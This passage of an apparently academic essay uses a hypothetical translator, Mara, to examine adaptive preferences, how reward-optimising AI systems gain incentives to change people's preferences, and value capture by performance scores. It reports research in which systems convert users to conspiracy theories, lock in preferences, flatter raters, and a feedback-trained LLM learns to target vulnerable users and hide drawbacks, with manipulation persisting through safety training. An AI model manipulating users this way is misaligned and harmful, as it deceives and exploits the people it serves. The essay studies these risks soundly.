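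Pettigrew writes about unjust pressure and leaves open what to say about cases without it, so applying his criterion to version B means extending it. The extended criterion fits the case better than Enoch's does. If Mara spent the year reading plain drafts closely and came to admire their clarity, she is like Holt. If she changed because she lost points for each slow sentence, the scores left her little room. If the system's drafts were the only translations she saw all year, she may have lacked the resources to judge what they were missing. But the criterion is vague about how much room is enough. Every job rewards some things and not others, and most people's tastes at work follow the rewards to some extent.

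### Dorsey: adaptation is a distraction

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are troubling. His argument has some appeal if we imagine that Mara has a colleague who never cared about rhythm. If indifference to rhythm is a defect, the colleague has it too, without having adapted to anything. If the problem is pressure or deception, those would be just as wrong if they had made Mara more careful. Enoch partly agrees with Dorsey, holding that adaptation without injustice leaves autonomy intact. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, also argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing.

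Two proposals identify a fault that only some adapted preferences have. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, a reply to Dorsey, argues that the fault lies in changing the meaning of the reasons behind a preference. Mara might make this error if she still said she cared about quality, but now meant by it a draft in which the system flags no mistakes. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued earlier, in *Sour grapes and character planning*, that character planning leaves a person's preferences coherent and sour grapes does not. Mara would be incoherent in roughly this way if she still admired rhythm in every novel she read but gave it no weight in her own work.

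If neither description fits Mara, Dorsey's point seems right about version B. Saying that her preference adapted describes how it formed but doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. A critic needs a further fact, such as a hidden explanation, a wrong done to her or the worth of what she gave up.

### When careful work is no longer for sale

Suppose the agency now has the system send out each draft after two minutes, and clients can't pay for anything slower. Mara stops caring about rhythm only after this change. The case now meets the strict definition in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023), which requires that a person's options shrink so that her favourite disappears, and that as a result she comes to rank the best remaining option strictly above the one she lost.

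In Costella's example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government closes the medical schools, after which he would rather be a farmer. Some theorists measure freedom by pooling two sets of options, finding the person's favourites in the pool and counting how many of them each set contains. Before the closure Bob has {doctor, farmer}, and afterwards only {farmer}. By his old preferences, the first set scores one and the second scores zero. Once he prefers farming, both sets score one, so he seems to have recovered his freedom by changing his mind. By the same measure, the agency would not have reduced Mara's freedom once she preferred volume.

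Costella avoids this result by considering how options contribute to self-expression. A choice expresses what someone cares about only if she could have chosen something meaningfully different. Mara may now be happy to produce a large volume of work, but she can no longer choose that over careful work, so she has lost something even by her current standards.

The change affects the other accounts differently. Colburn's objection is more likely to apply, since "it was only ever vanity" is the sort of thing people tell themselves about what they can't have. For Pettigrew, Mara has lost a resource, because she no longer works on careful sentences and so can't compare the two by attending to them. Enoch's answer depends on whether she was entitled to what disappeared. He says that if Aesop had taken away the fox's own grapes, the fox's new preference would not have been autonomous. But translators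 have no obvious right to have anyone sell careful prose, so by his criterion a fair commercial decision to stop selling it would not make Mara's new preference non-autonomous, however much it changed her.

### Whether Mara's agreement counts

Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. Suppose the agency needs its translators' permission to record and score every edit they make, and Mara signs after a year under the system.

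If Mara signs because she would otherwise lose her job, her preferences may not have adapted at all. In Enoch's view, people consent to one option rather than another. Mara has agreed to scoring rather than unemployment, but she hasn't agreed to having only those two choices, so the agency can't use her signature to justify the lack of a third.

She might instead sign because she now likes being scored. Enoch thinks consent can be valid even when it rests on an adapted preference. If the teenager who turned to philosophy lets a friend take her instruments, the friend hasn't stolen them. But if somebody had lied to her about her talent, her permission might not have its full force, even if the friend had nothing to do with the lie. The friend could at least plead ignorance, but that excuse would be much weaker for an agency that had used unjust means to produce the preference it now relies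 on.

Pettigrew likewise treats defective consent as a matter of degree. He describes someone who gives away an ornament because a bullying family punished every wish she had for herself. Accepting it is wrong, but perhaps less wrong than taking it when she hasn't offered it. If there was no injustice in version B, neither philosopher has given a reason to set Mara's signature aside. Colburn's theory gives one if her liking for the scores depends on her not seeing where that liking came from.

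Mara's consent is weak, but that doesn't entitle a manager to overrule her. Enoch accepts that choices shaped by injustice lose one of the usual protections against interference, but he denies that this alone is a reason to interfere. Her sovereignty, in Enoch's sense, is still at stake. A manager who moved her off the fast queue because her liking for it was "not really hers" would be making a second decision for her. It would be more respectful to restore the slower queue, show her how her habits had changed and ask her again. Better still, the agency could have asked her before the system arrived, while she still judged by her earlier standards, although she would have had to guess what a year of scoring would be like.

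## Why an optimising system can gain from changing preferences

In version C, changing what Mara wants raises her output, so a system that keeps whatever raises output may change her preferences without anyone planning it. An objective creates an influence incentive when the best way to meet it includes changing people's preferences. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail when such incentives arise, mostly for systems that developers train on human approval. An output score works differently, but approval is the easier case to start with.

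### A model of a person who can change

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The standard model has a state s (how the world is), an action a (what the system does) and a fixed reward function R, which gives each action a number. Carroll and colleagues point out that a fixed R is unrealistic when the reward represents a person's judgement, because people change, and the system itself may change them.

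Their dynamic-reward model therefore adds a variable θ (theta) for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action a can change both the state of the world, s, and the person's θ, so the model gives the probability of reaching s′ and θ′ next, given the present s, θ and a. For Mara, s could be her queue of jobs, a the next message the system sends her, and θ whether she cares about careful sentences. She may score the same message quite differently if she cares more about working fast than about writing carefully.

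Since θ is so broad, a change in θ isn't always a change in preference. Someone who refuses breakfast because she has just eaten may count as having a new reward function if the method for learning her rewards doesn't separate being full from a change in taste.

The model defines influence by comparison with inaction. If the system always did nothing, θ would still follow some course over time, which Carroll and colleagues call its natural evolution. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, influences the person if it makes the likely course of θ different from that. If Mara would have tired of rhythm at the same rate had the system done nothing, the system hasn't influenced her. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that best meets it influences the person.

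### Why it pays to convert Bob

The main example concerns a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary state. Bob's scores depend on which state he is in:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

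Suppose the objective is to maximise the sum of Bob's scores, each given from his point of view at that moment. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 at the first step and +100 at each later one, or 100H − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing is better, with 20 against 0. Over three, showing him conspiracy theories is better, with 100 against 30, and the gap widens with each further step. The best policy for any horizon of three steps or more is therefore to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted, although ordinary Bob never wants to see such material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist.

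One could object that −100 understates how bad conversion is for Bob, and that ordinary Bob should give it a negative score that grows with the time he would spend converted. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever. They also note that adding up the scores assumes that Bob's −100 before conversion and his +100 afterwards are on the same scale, which is disputed in philosophy and economics.

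Bob's case illustrates a more general result, which they prove as their Theorem 1. It covers a simple class of situations in which the person has two possible cognitive states, nothing is random, and one particular action moves her permanently from the first state to the second. If the average score per step that the system can earn after the change is higher than the best average it can earn without it, then over a long enough horizon the system has an incentive to change her. A one-off cost, however large, eventually loses to a lasting gain, however small. (Bob doesn't strictly belong to this class, because he reverts when the system stops, but the arithmetic is similar.)

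Developers can remove some of these incentives by keeping horizons short, but others remain. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a longer horizon can discourage it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn how to make people addicted. No general rule about horizons would have predicted the pattern in one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, where influence is impossible over one step, not worthwhile for the system over two to five, worthwhile over six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen.

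### Eight objectives and how they fail

If changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem, perhaps changing whose judgement counts will. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person judges it at the time | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step, as she judges it at the end | Ignores her earlier objections entirely |
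| Initial reward | Every step, by her standards at the start | Can lock her in, or leave her miserable by her later standards |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, by the standards she would have had if the system had done nothing | Can't help her improve on that course, and may still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, with a ban on altering the natural course of θ | Often leaves the system little to do |
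| Myopic reward | The present step only, as she judges it now | Still favours influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one "correct" set of standards | Somebody has to choose the standards, and the system may still push her away from them |
| ParetoUD | Policies that every version of her rates at least as highly as inaction, with no further gain possible for one version without loss to another | Often only inaction qualifies |

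Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings, can resemble final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot trained this way can gain by flattering the rater or hiding information.

Real-time and final reward both favour converting Bob. If he starts out ordinary, the initial, natural shifts, constrained, myopic and ParetoUD objectives all favour leaving him alone. But in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, three of these five favour a bad outcome. A man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate it once he did. The initial, natural shifts and myopic objectives all favour pushing him into poetry, because he would approve of this beforehand.

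The remaining two objectives, the constrained objective and ParetoUD, avoid clearly bad influence in these examples mostly by recommending inaction. Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD is so conservative that it would probably recommend doing nothing in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues agree that it is conservative, but suggest that developers should ask whether to build the system at all if no action would be acceptable to every version of a person. ParetoUD might allow a tool that saves Mara typing, since both the careful and the fast Mara could welcome it. It would rule out the messages in version C if the careful Mara preferred having no system to receiving them.

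Another example in the paper suggests that no formula of this kind could be right every time. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while tired but wants once she has energy. Her scores match Bob's in every cell of the table above. Many people would side with ordinary Bob and with energetic Diana, but an objective based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike. Similarly, an old editor who cured Mara of fussiness and a scoring system that wore down her craft might produce identical scores before and after, so whatever makes one better than the other would have to come from outside the model.

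### Reward lock-in

A system that uses initial reward always evaluates outcomes by Bob's original standards, so it gains nothing by giving him new ones. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the system's best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he recovers, to convert him again against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapted the term from value lock-in, which usually concerns whole societies rather than one person dealing with one system.

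Relearning Bob's preferences every few months may not help. If the system has maintained the change in his preferences, he will say that he wants more of what it already provides.

A system can lock in a person's preferences without persuasion, by limiting what the person can do. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked in which a person and a robot make soup, and doing a task makes the person like it more. A player who only likes delivering finished dishes might pick up an onion on the way past, put it in a pot and start to enjoy that too. Under initial reward, the robot gains by blocking the onions to prevent this. Under real-time reward, it gains by blocking the plates until the player handles onions instead and learns to like it. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes handling onions has more chances to be pleased.

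A system that judged everything by the standards Mara held when it arrived would have a similar reason to preserve her love of rhythm. It might never show her that readers preferred her plainer drafts, because learning this could change her mind. She would then keep her original preference only because the system had removed her chances to reconsider it.

### When the score is output

All eight objectives are built from the person's own evaluations. Carroll and colleagues wanted to show that undesirable influence is hard to avoid even for developers who care only about users' welfare, and they add that commercial pressure makes it harder still. An output score leaves out the person's evaluations. If the system is rewarded for pages per day, its reward function stays the same whatever Mara thinks of the pages, so nobody has to decide whether the earlier or the later Mara should judge the system.

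Her preferences still affect the score because they affect how she works. Suppose that shifting them causes a one-time loss of 6 units of output, while she reads the messages and gets used to a new way of working, and a gain of 2 units a day from the first day. The net gain over H days is 2H − 6 units. The agency loses 2 units over two days, breaks even over three and gains over any longer period. Over a working year of 250 days, it gains 494 units.

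Bob's dislike of conspiracy theories entered the sum as −100. Mara might detest the messages just as much, but her dislike counts only if she slows down, complains at length or leaves. An agency with a long queue of applicants would therefore have a stronger incentive to change its workers' preferences than one that struggles to hire.

An approval score also requires the person to end up approving, whereas an output score can rise whether or not Mara ends up content. If anxiety about falling behind raised her output as much as a sincere love of volume, both would raise the score equally. Her contentment in version B makes the case philosophically difficult, but an output score doesn't reward contentment itself.

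In some workplaces, though, an output score gives the system no reason to change workers' preferences. If the system sends out every draft after two minutes whatever Mara does, her care for rhythm no longer affects output, so the system gains nothing by removing it. If clients return careless work and the agency counts only accepted pages, the system may even gain by strengthening her care. The incentive depends on what the agency counts and how much Mara can still affect the result.

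### Incentives and side effects

A system can gain from changing people's opinions, or it can change them only as a side effect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) separates these cases with a causal diagram. For a recommender system, one arrow runs from the posts it shows to the user's opinions, and another from those opinions to clicks, which are its score. The system can have an instrumental control incentive, meaning an incentive to use the opinions as a tool, only if such a path runs from its decision through the opinions to the score. The paper tests for this incentive by supposing that a different decision could affect the score only through the user's opinions. If that would change the expected score under every best policy, the system has something to gain by controlling the opinions. If the posts change opinions that have no effect on clicks, the change is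 a side effect.

Carroll and colleagues use a wider definition, which counts a side effect as an incentive if every best policy produces it. They argue that successful optimisation will change the person whether or not the change is a side effect, which is a good reason to measure both kinds of change. But the narrower definition is more useful for choosing a remedy, since changing the score can remove the gain from influence without preventing side effects.

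In version B, the system's scores and defaults affect Mara's tastes, and her tastes affect her output, so the diagram shows that an incentive to change her tastes is possible. Whether that incentive operates depends on how the system learned its behaviour. If its developers trained it only to shorten the time spent on a single draft and then left it alone, changes in her tastes over the year never affected the score it was trained on, and the drift is a side effect. If it keeps adjusting its defaults in response to monthly output, the drift may be part of what it has learned to produce, though Mara would look the same in both cases.

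The agency can also create the incentive through how it chooses a tool. Suppose it tries five ordinary tools, none of which learns, and keeps the one that gets work done fastest. After a one-week trial, it will probably choose the tool with the best drafts. After a year-long trial, it may choose the one that did most to make its translators less fussy, without knowing why that tool was fastest.

A system can learn to gain from changing people's preferences only if its actions can change them and its score covers enough time to include the benefit. It must also vary its actions, or it will never find the ones that work. It doesn't have to observe preferences directly or have any concept of a preference. A record of which messages came before higher output may be enough. Information about individuals matters when different people respond to different things.

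Experiments with simulated users show that a chatbot can need little information to identify users who will reward harmful encouragement. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users asked for advice about tempting but harmful behaviour, and some gave better ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. When only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

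In another of their settings, which is closer to Bob's case, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it. The harmful advice raised the model's reward only through its effect on the user's later ratings, as an influence incentive requires.

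The researchers call this second setup unrealistic, and simulated users can't show how often real people would respond in the same way. The model was also trained on approval, and none of the simulated users were at work. The results do establish that ordinary training can produce such strategies within a few rounds, without anyone specifying them. The strategies were also hard to remove. Mixing in safety training had little effect. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often did no worse than before.

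Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the score instead. They would reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made, so the system gains nothing by altering the user. Mara's system would similarly be rewarded for the output that her January self would have produced with its help. This would remove the gain from changing her tastes, as long as the predictions accurately described her as she was in January. The system could still change her tastes as a side effect, and the agency would be paying for a system that optimises hypothetical output rather than the pages the agency sells.

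### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that such solutions treat every change in preferences as suspect. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. He would be grateful to a system that influenced him to like them. Ashton and Franklin argue that no analysis of causes can separate welcome from unwelcome changes unless it includes people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences.

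They propose that a system should predict how a recommendation would change a person and ask her before making it, as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. In version C, the agency would have to tell Mara that a series of messages was likely to make her care less about style, and she could refuse them. That would be clearly better than sending them secretly.

It would also require a system that can forecast changes in her preferences, the ability version C exploits. If the system were still scored on output, it would gain by wording the question so that she agreed. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system might change the user's meta-preferences first and then act on them with her approval, and they leave open how easy this would be. They describe meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, since a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants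 for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But a year of daily scores would influence the user for much longer than a restaurant sign does, so it might change her meta-preferences too.

It is also unclear which meta-preferences to consult. One option is to use those a person would have with full information and plenty of time to think. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing those conditions also expresses a meta-preference, since some people feel that their truest preferences emerge in emotional moments. The dynamic-reward model doesn't settle this either. Its reward functions score actions, and can register a dislike of being changed only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting these functions score the change from one θ to another. Mara could then give a low score to losing her care for rhythm, whatever she thought afterwards. Someone would still have to decide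 whether the earlier or later Mara's score should count.

### Limiting how far a system can move someone

Kanwal and Tran would let AI systems influence preferences, but only up to a limit. Their bounded-influence rule compares a person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under a baseline policy, π₀. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the rule sets two limits:

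- The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget, B.
- Δ(t) must never exceed a maximum, δ_max.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 could measure Mara's care for rhythm, which would have stayed at 10 under the baseline but falls by one point a month under the system. The gap is 1 after the first month, then 2, 3 and 4, so four months use up a budget of 10. Because the rule adds up the gap at every step, a single lasting change also keeps using the budget. A two-point drop that persisted would use it up in five months.

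Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but their formula uses it to cap the size of the gap. A sudden fall of two points and a gradual one therefore reach the same maximum. The rule also compares averages, so if the agency applied it to the whole staff at once, a system that strongly affected 2% of them could stay well within the limit. The formula also measures distance without direction, so it would treat a change caused by a superb teacher the same as an equally large change caused by a flatterer.

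They add four other constraints, partly to judge the quality of a change. The system should not put a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values into conflict with one another, and the person should endorse the outcome when she looks back. The system should also not worsen factual errors that shape what she wants, and it should preserve her options when her real preferences are uncertain. The constraint on factual errors would rule out a false message in version C, and the one on options would favour keeping a slower queue. But version B might easily satisfy the other two. Mara endorses the result at the end of the year, and a translator who has stopped caring about craft feels less conflict over her quota than one who still cares. The case against version B would then rest mostly on bounded influence, which depends on the baseline.

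Suppose Mara's care falls from 10 to 3 over the year. If her job would otherwise have stayed the same and her score would have remained at 10, the system lowered it by seven points. If falling prices would have lowered it to 5 anyway, the system lowered it by two. If the agency would otherwise have hired a human manager who set the same quotas and had the same effect, the system made no difference. All three are reasonable baselines for what would have happened without the system.

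The literature also offers no neutral baseline. Ashton and Franklin criticise an earlier proposal that treated a person's response to random recommendations as her natural development. That response is convenient to simulate but has little to do with what she wants. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They admit that the choice involves value judgements, and that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. In those cases, it would discourage changes that might repair the damage.

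The comparison is even harder when many people use similar systems. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models populations rather than single users, including how alignment interacts with a changing environment and with the ties between people. Mara learns what counts as good prose partly from her colleagues. If the system has changed them too, taking it away from her alone would not show what she would have cared about without it.

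The agency also has an interest in the answer, because on the earlier numbers a strict limit could reduce its output by up to 494 units a year for each translator like Mara. If the agency is allowed to choose its own baseline, it can compare the system with a sufficiently demanding human manager and comply without changing anything.

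## When a performance measure replaces a person's values

An output score can guide a system's behaviour without Mara seeing it. Once she sees it, she may start to judge her own work by it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture, in which a simplified, usually numerical, version of a person's values takes over their reasoning.

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, begins with a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but steps, unlike friendship, had a clear number attached.

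### Three steps

Nguyen defines value capture as follows:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of some value, which is typically simplified, standardised or numerical.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

The word "unmodified" matters because Nguyen doesn't object to getting values from other people. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he then worked out for himself what moved him in it. That isn't capture, and neither is Mara's love of rhythm if she picked it up from writers she admired and made it her own. People can be captured even if they consent, as when someone buys a Fitbit hoping that the step count will take over, and it does.

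The word "dominate" excludes numbers that people keep under their own control. Someone who wants to feel better in her body may aim for a step count for a few months, then check whether she feels better and change the target if she doesn't. She is using the count as a heuristic, or rule of thumb. Nguyen has heard many people say they started this way and found years later that they had forgotten what the number was for.

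Capture can be hard to detect because people may keep describing their values in the same words. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth but judge her articles by their citation counts. Nguyen calls this application capture, since the measure now determines how she applies her value, even though she still describes it the same way.

### Law school rankings and Goodhart's law

Nguyen's main case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Before the magazine *US News and World Report* began to rank them, the schools had different missions, such as training corporate lawyers or serving poor communities. Applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, they dominated most applicants' choices. A school that kept an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants,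 so most schools reorganised themselves around the magazine's formula.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people treat it as a target. *A Philosopher’s Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score*, Rothfeld's (2026) review of Nguyen's 2026 book *The Score*, repeats an example. Law schools scored higher when they rejected more applicants, so they spent money encouraging unlikely candidates to apply. This made the rejection rate a worse measure of selectivity. The administrators may have hated recruiting these applicants, and their own values needn't have changed. Nguyen thinks perverse incentives could explain their behaviour. He sees value capture in the students, most of whom seemed to care about a school's rank for its own sake.

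Capture can also occur where Goodhart's law doesn't apply. John and Shelley's step counts may have remained a good guide to how far they walked. Value drift, a gradual change in someone's values, differs from both because it need not involve a measure, as when a person slowly comes to prefer gardening to parties.

### Why simple measures win

Performance measures appeal to people partly because people tend to trust information they find easy to process, and numbers are familiar and easy. A clear target also relieves people of difficult trade-offs. Nguyen compares this to the pleasure of a game, in which players know exactly what to do and how well they have done it.

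Measured results are also easy to justify to others. If Mara reports that she translated 20% more pages this month, her manager understands at once. If she reports that she fixed the rhythm of a paragraph, she has to explain to someone who may not hear the rhythm why it matters. The designers in *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* felt a similar pressure as their workplaces adopted AI, and they came to discuss rigour and autonomy in terms of what the technology was worth to them, their team or their company.

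Institutions need measures that people in different places can apply in the same way. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only locals could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can use it far more easily, but it doesn't measure whether the land can feed anyone.

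### The case against capture

Nguyen's argument has four steps:

1. People live better when their values fit their own character and circumstances.
2. They find that fit by living under a value for a time, noticing how it goes and adjusting it.
3. A measure that serves a large institution has to stay the same for everyone, so individuals can't adjust it.
4. Someone who adopts such a measure as her own value therefore gives up the adjusting, and her values are likely to fit her worse.

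The second step draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who treats interest and boredom as evidence about whether a value suits someone. Nguyen's own rock climbing is an example. He was miserable when he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale, so he began looking for elegant climbs and tried to do them with as much control as he could. He came home from these restored.

A person who adopts the measure hands over the work of deciding what matters. This seems like a loss of autonomy, and in a preprint of the paper, Nguyen described deliberation over one's values as a central part of autonomy. In the published version, he reports that an earlier argument based on autonomy did not hold up against feminist work on relational autonomy, and that he is undecided whether a better one is possible. He argues instrumentally instead, recommending control over one's values because it produces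 better values.

This caution is sensible, because a captured person may be energetic and wholehearted, and so pass Frankfurt's test. But an instrumental argument needs evidence that captured people live worse, and Nguyen offers more evidence that capture occurs than that it has this effect. The law school research describes how students chose schools but doesn't show that they ended up at ones that suited them less, and the climbing story is about one man.

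### Defenders of measures

People often choose measures because they help. The game designer Jane McGonigal argues that gamification, which adds features such as points and levels to ordinary activities, can make monotonous tasks fun. An unsigned essay, *Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, argues that a Fitbit owner did reflect on her values when she decided to buy it. The essay finds nothing wrong with this if she adopted the measure willingly and sometimes checks that her reasons still hold. Nguyen could accept most of that, since someone who keeps checking has the number under her own control. But Nguyen disagrees about the owner who never checks again, replying that her consent doesn't make the value fit her any better.

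Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, gives a more challenging case, in which capture helps because the simplified value is inaccurate. Consider a woman for whom moderate drinking would be ideal but who is at high risk of alcoholism. To use invented numbers, suppose each drink has a one in 1,000 chance of making her an alcoholic. Any single drink may be worth that risk, but over 1,000 drinks the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. She would be safer and live better if she believed, falsely, that no drink is ever worth the risk, and an app that counts her sober days might help her believe this. Ridge acknowledges some evidence that absolute rules can backfire, because people who slip once may assume that all is lost and binge.

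Mara's fussiness could have the same structure. She can spend ten minutes on one sentence without harm, but doing so for every sentence would ruin her income. A crude belief that rhythm is never worth more than a minute might serve her well, even by her original standards. Capture can therefore be good for someone, but this is a weak defence of the agency, because Ridge's drinker uses the app to protect her own interests, whereas the agency chose its score to raise output. Ridge also considers gamification much more promising outside the workplace, where people take it up for themselves.

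Shared measures also make cooperation possible, and Nguyen agrees that cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates requires targets that everyone counts in the same way. He proposes "value federalism", in which people pursue some values at the largest scale and others locally or alone. Even a democratic group has to leave out some of what its members value when it acts at scale. In a slightly fictionalised example, humanities staff at his university agree to campaign for 5% more posts and greater racial diversity. Nguyen would also have liked to push for creative work, but the campaign leaves it out because nobody could track creativity over the years.

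*The Score* gives more weight to the benefits of measures. A 99% Invisible podcast episode about the book, also called *The Score*, recounts its example of policing in New York. Counting arrests and closed cases at first exposed corruption and bias, though officers later learned to improve their figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes. A score could likewise protect Mara by exposing a manager who gives the best jobs to friends.

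In the book, Nguyen also asks why scores are enjoyable in games and deadening at work. Players take on a game's goal temporarily and can stop whenever they like, but an employee who ignores her targets may lose her job. A report of a talk on the book, Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026), describes value capture as losing the ability to opt out and assess whether something matters. The 2024 definition is broader and covers people who could take off their Fitbits at any time. For those who can't quit, Nguyen suggests some ironic distance, such as wanting subscribers only as a means of communicating and being willing to give some up. He doesn't claim that this solves the problem, and Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes his admission near the end of the book that escape is "incredibly hard".

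### Has the score captured Mara?

Mara's year under the system in version B satisfies the first two steps of the definition but not necessarily the third, because she could have lost a value without adopting the score in its place. She may now do her job competently while saving her enthusiasm for the garden.

The agency could test this by guaranteeing Mara's pay and job, then scoring her on how few corrections each client makes instead of on how many pages she completes. If she had drifted, she would hardly care about the new score. But if she began to feel that a day with few corrections was a good day, whatever she thought of the prose, the score would have captured her values. She might not notice this if she still said that she valued quality.

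If Mara is captured, we can use Nguyen's argument to identify a specific fault in how she now holds her values, which the idea of adaptation did not provide. She no longer adjusts them in light of her own experience. But her contentment makes the harm harder to establish, because by Millgram's test it is some evidence that the new value suits her. Nguyen could answer that Mara hasn't tried anything else for a year and might be happier if she did. That is plausible, but it is a guess. If she had always found style a burden, the score might fit her better than her old ideal.

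### What AI adds to a scoreboard

A monthly chart on the office wall could capture Mara's values without any AI. In *C Thi Nguyen*, a 2026 interview in Prospect, Nguyen describes recent algorithms as the latest step in a 400-year spread of data-gathering and bureaucracy. A monthly chart leaves Mara weeks to judge her sentences by ear, whereas a system that scores each sentence as she types shows her a score before she has formed her own judgement. That probably makes capture more likely, though Nguyen's cases don't test it.

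AI also makes a score easier for the agency to change. Fitbit owners, law students and Mara can't change the measures that guide them, but Mara's agency could revise its formula overnight. If the score has replaced her own values, whoever sets the formula can change what she cares about without giving her a reason. An AI system that sets the formula to raise output may have an influence incentive to do this.

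Hiding the score would prevent this kind of capture. Egerton (2025), in *The Gamification of Games and Inhibited Play*, imagines a bored manager who watches workers on a security camera and secretly awards them points. Their work isn't gamified, because they don't know about the points and their motives stay the same. But Mara can't dispute a score she can't see, so secrecy would protect her values while reducing her say over her work.

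Personal scoring might instead weaken Nguyen's third step, which assumes that a measure has to be the same for everyone. An AI system could judge Mara by standards she chose and revised, and another translator by different ones. It could also give comments rather than a number. Nguyen notes that written feedback can address each student's own goals, while administrators prefer grades because they can compare and average them. Software that can read thousands of comments makes written feedback easier to use. But the agency would still want to know whom to promote, and if the system reduced the comments to a ranking, translators would again be judged by a common measure.

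Some researchers want AI to work with richer descriptions of what people value. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend combining several measures, adding qualitative accounts and involving the people affected. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value", which record the reasons and social meanings behind a value, making it harder for an institution to reduce "meaningful connection" to a count of daily users. It describes a project that asked Americans which values should guide ChatGPT's replies in particular situations. In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This result is encouraging about fairness, but it doesn't show whether people who work under such a system keep their own judgement.

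*Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that defining a value more precisely won't help, because even a well-specified value leaves less room for the original one once it becomes a target for optimisation. If the system learned to score rhythm very well, Mara might write for the score and stop noticing when a clumsy sentence suits the clumsy character who speaks it. This risk is serious if she treats the score as final, but much smaller if she can question it, overrule it and change what it measures, since she would then be using it as a heuristic.

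A system that fits values to people better than they can themselves is a harder case for Nguyen. It might infer from years of Mara's edits and remarks which kinds of translation absorb her, and suggest standards that suit her better than any she would have found alone. Nguyen expects individuals to be best at fitting values to themselves because they know their own circumstances and feelings in more detail than a distant institution does. A system that had followed Mara that closely might not have the institution's disadvantage. If it did better than she could, his instrumental argument would favour following its suggestions. Anyone who still objected would have to hold that working out one's own values matters in itself, which is the claim about autonomy that Nguyen leaves undecided.

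## What experiments show about AI use and people's values

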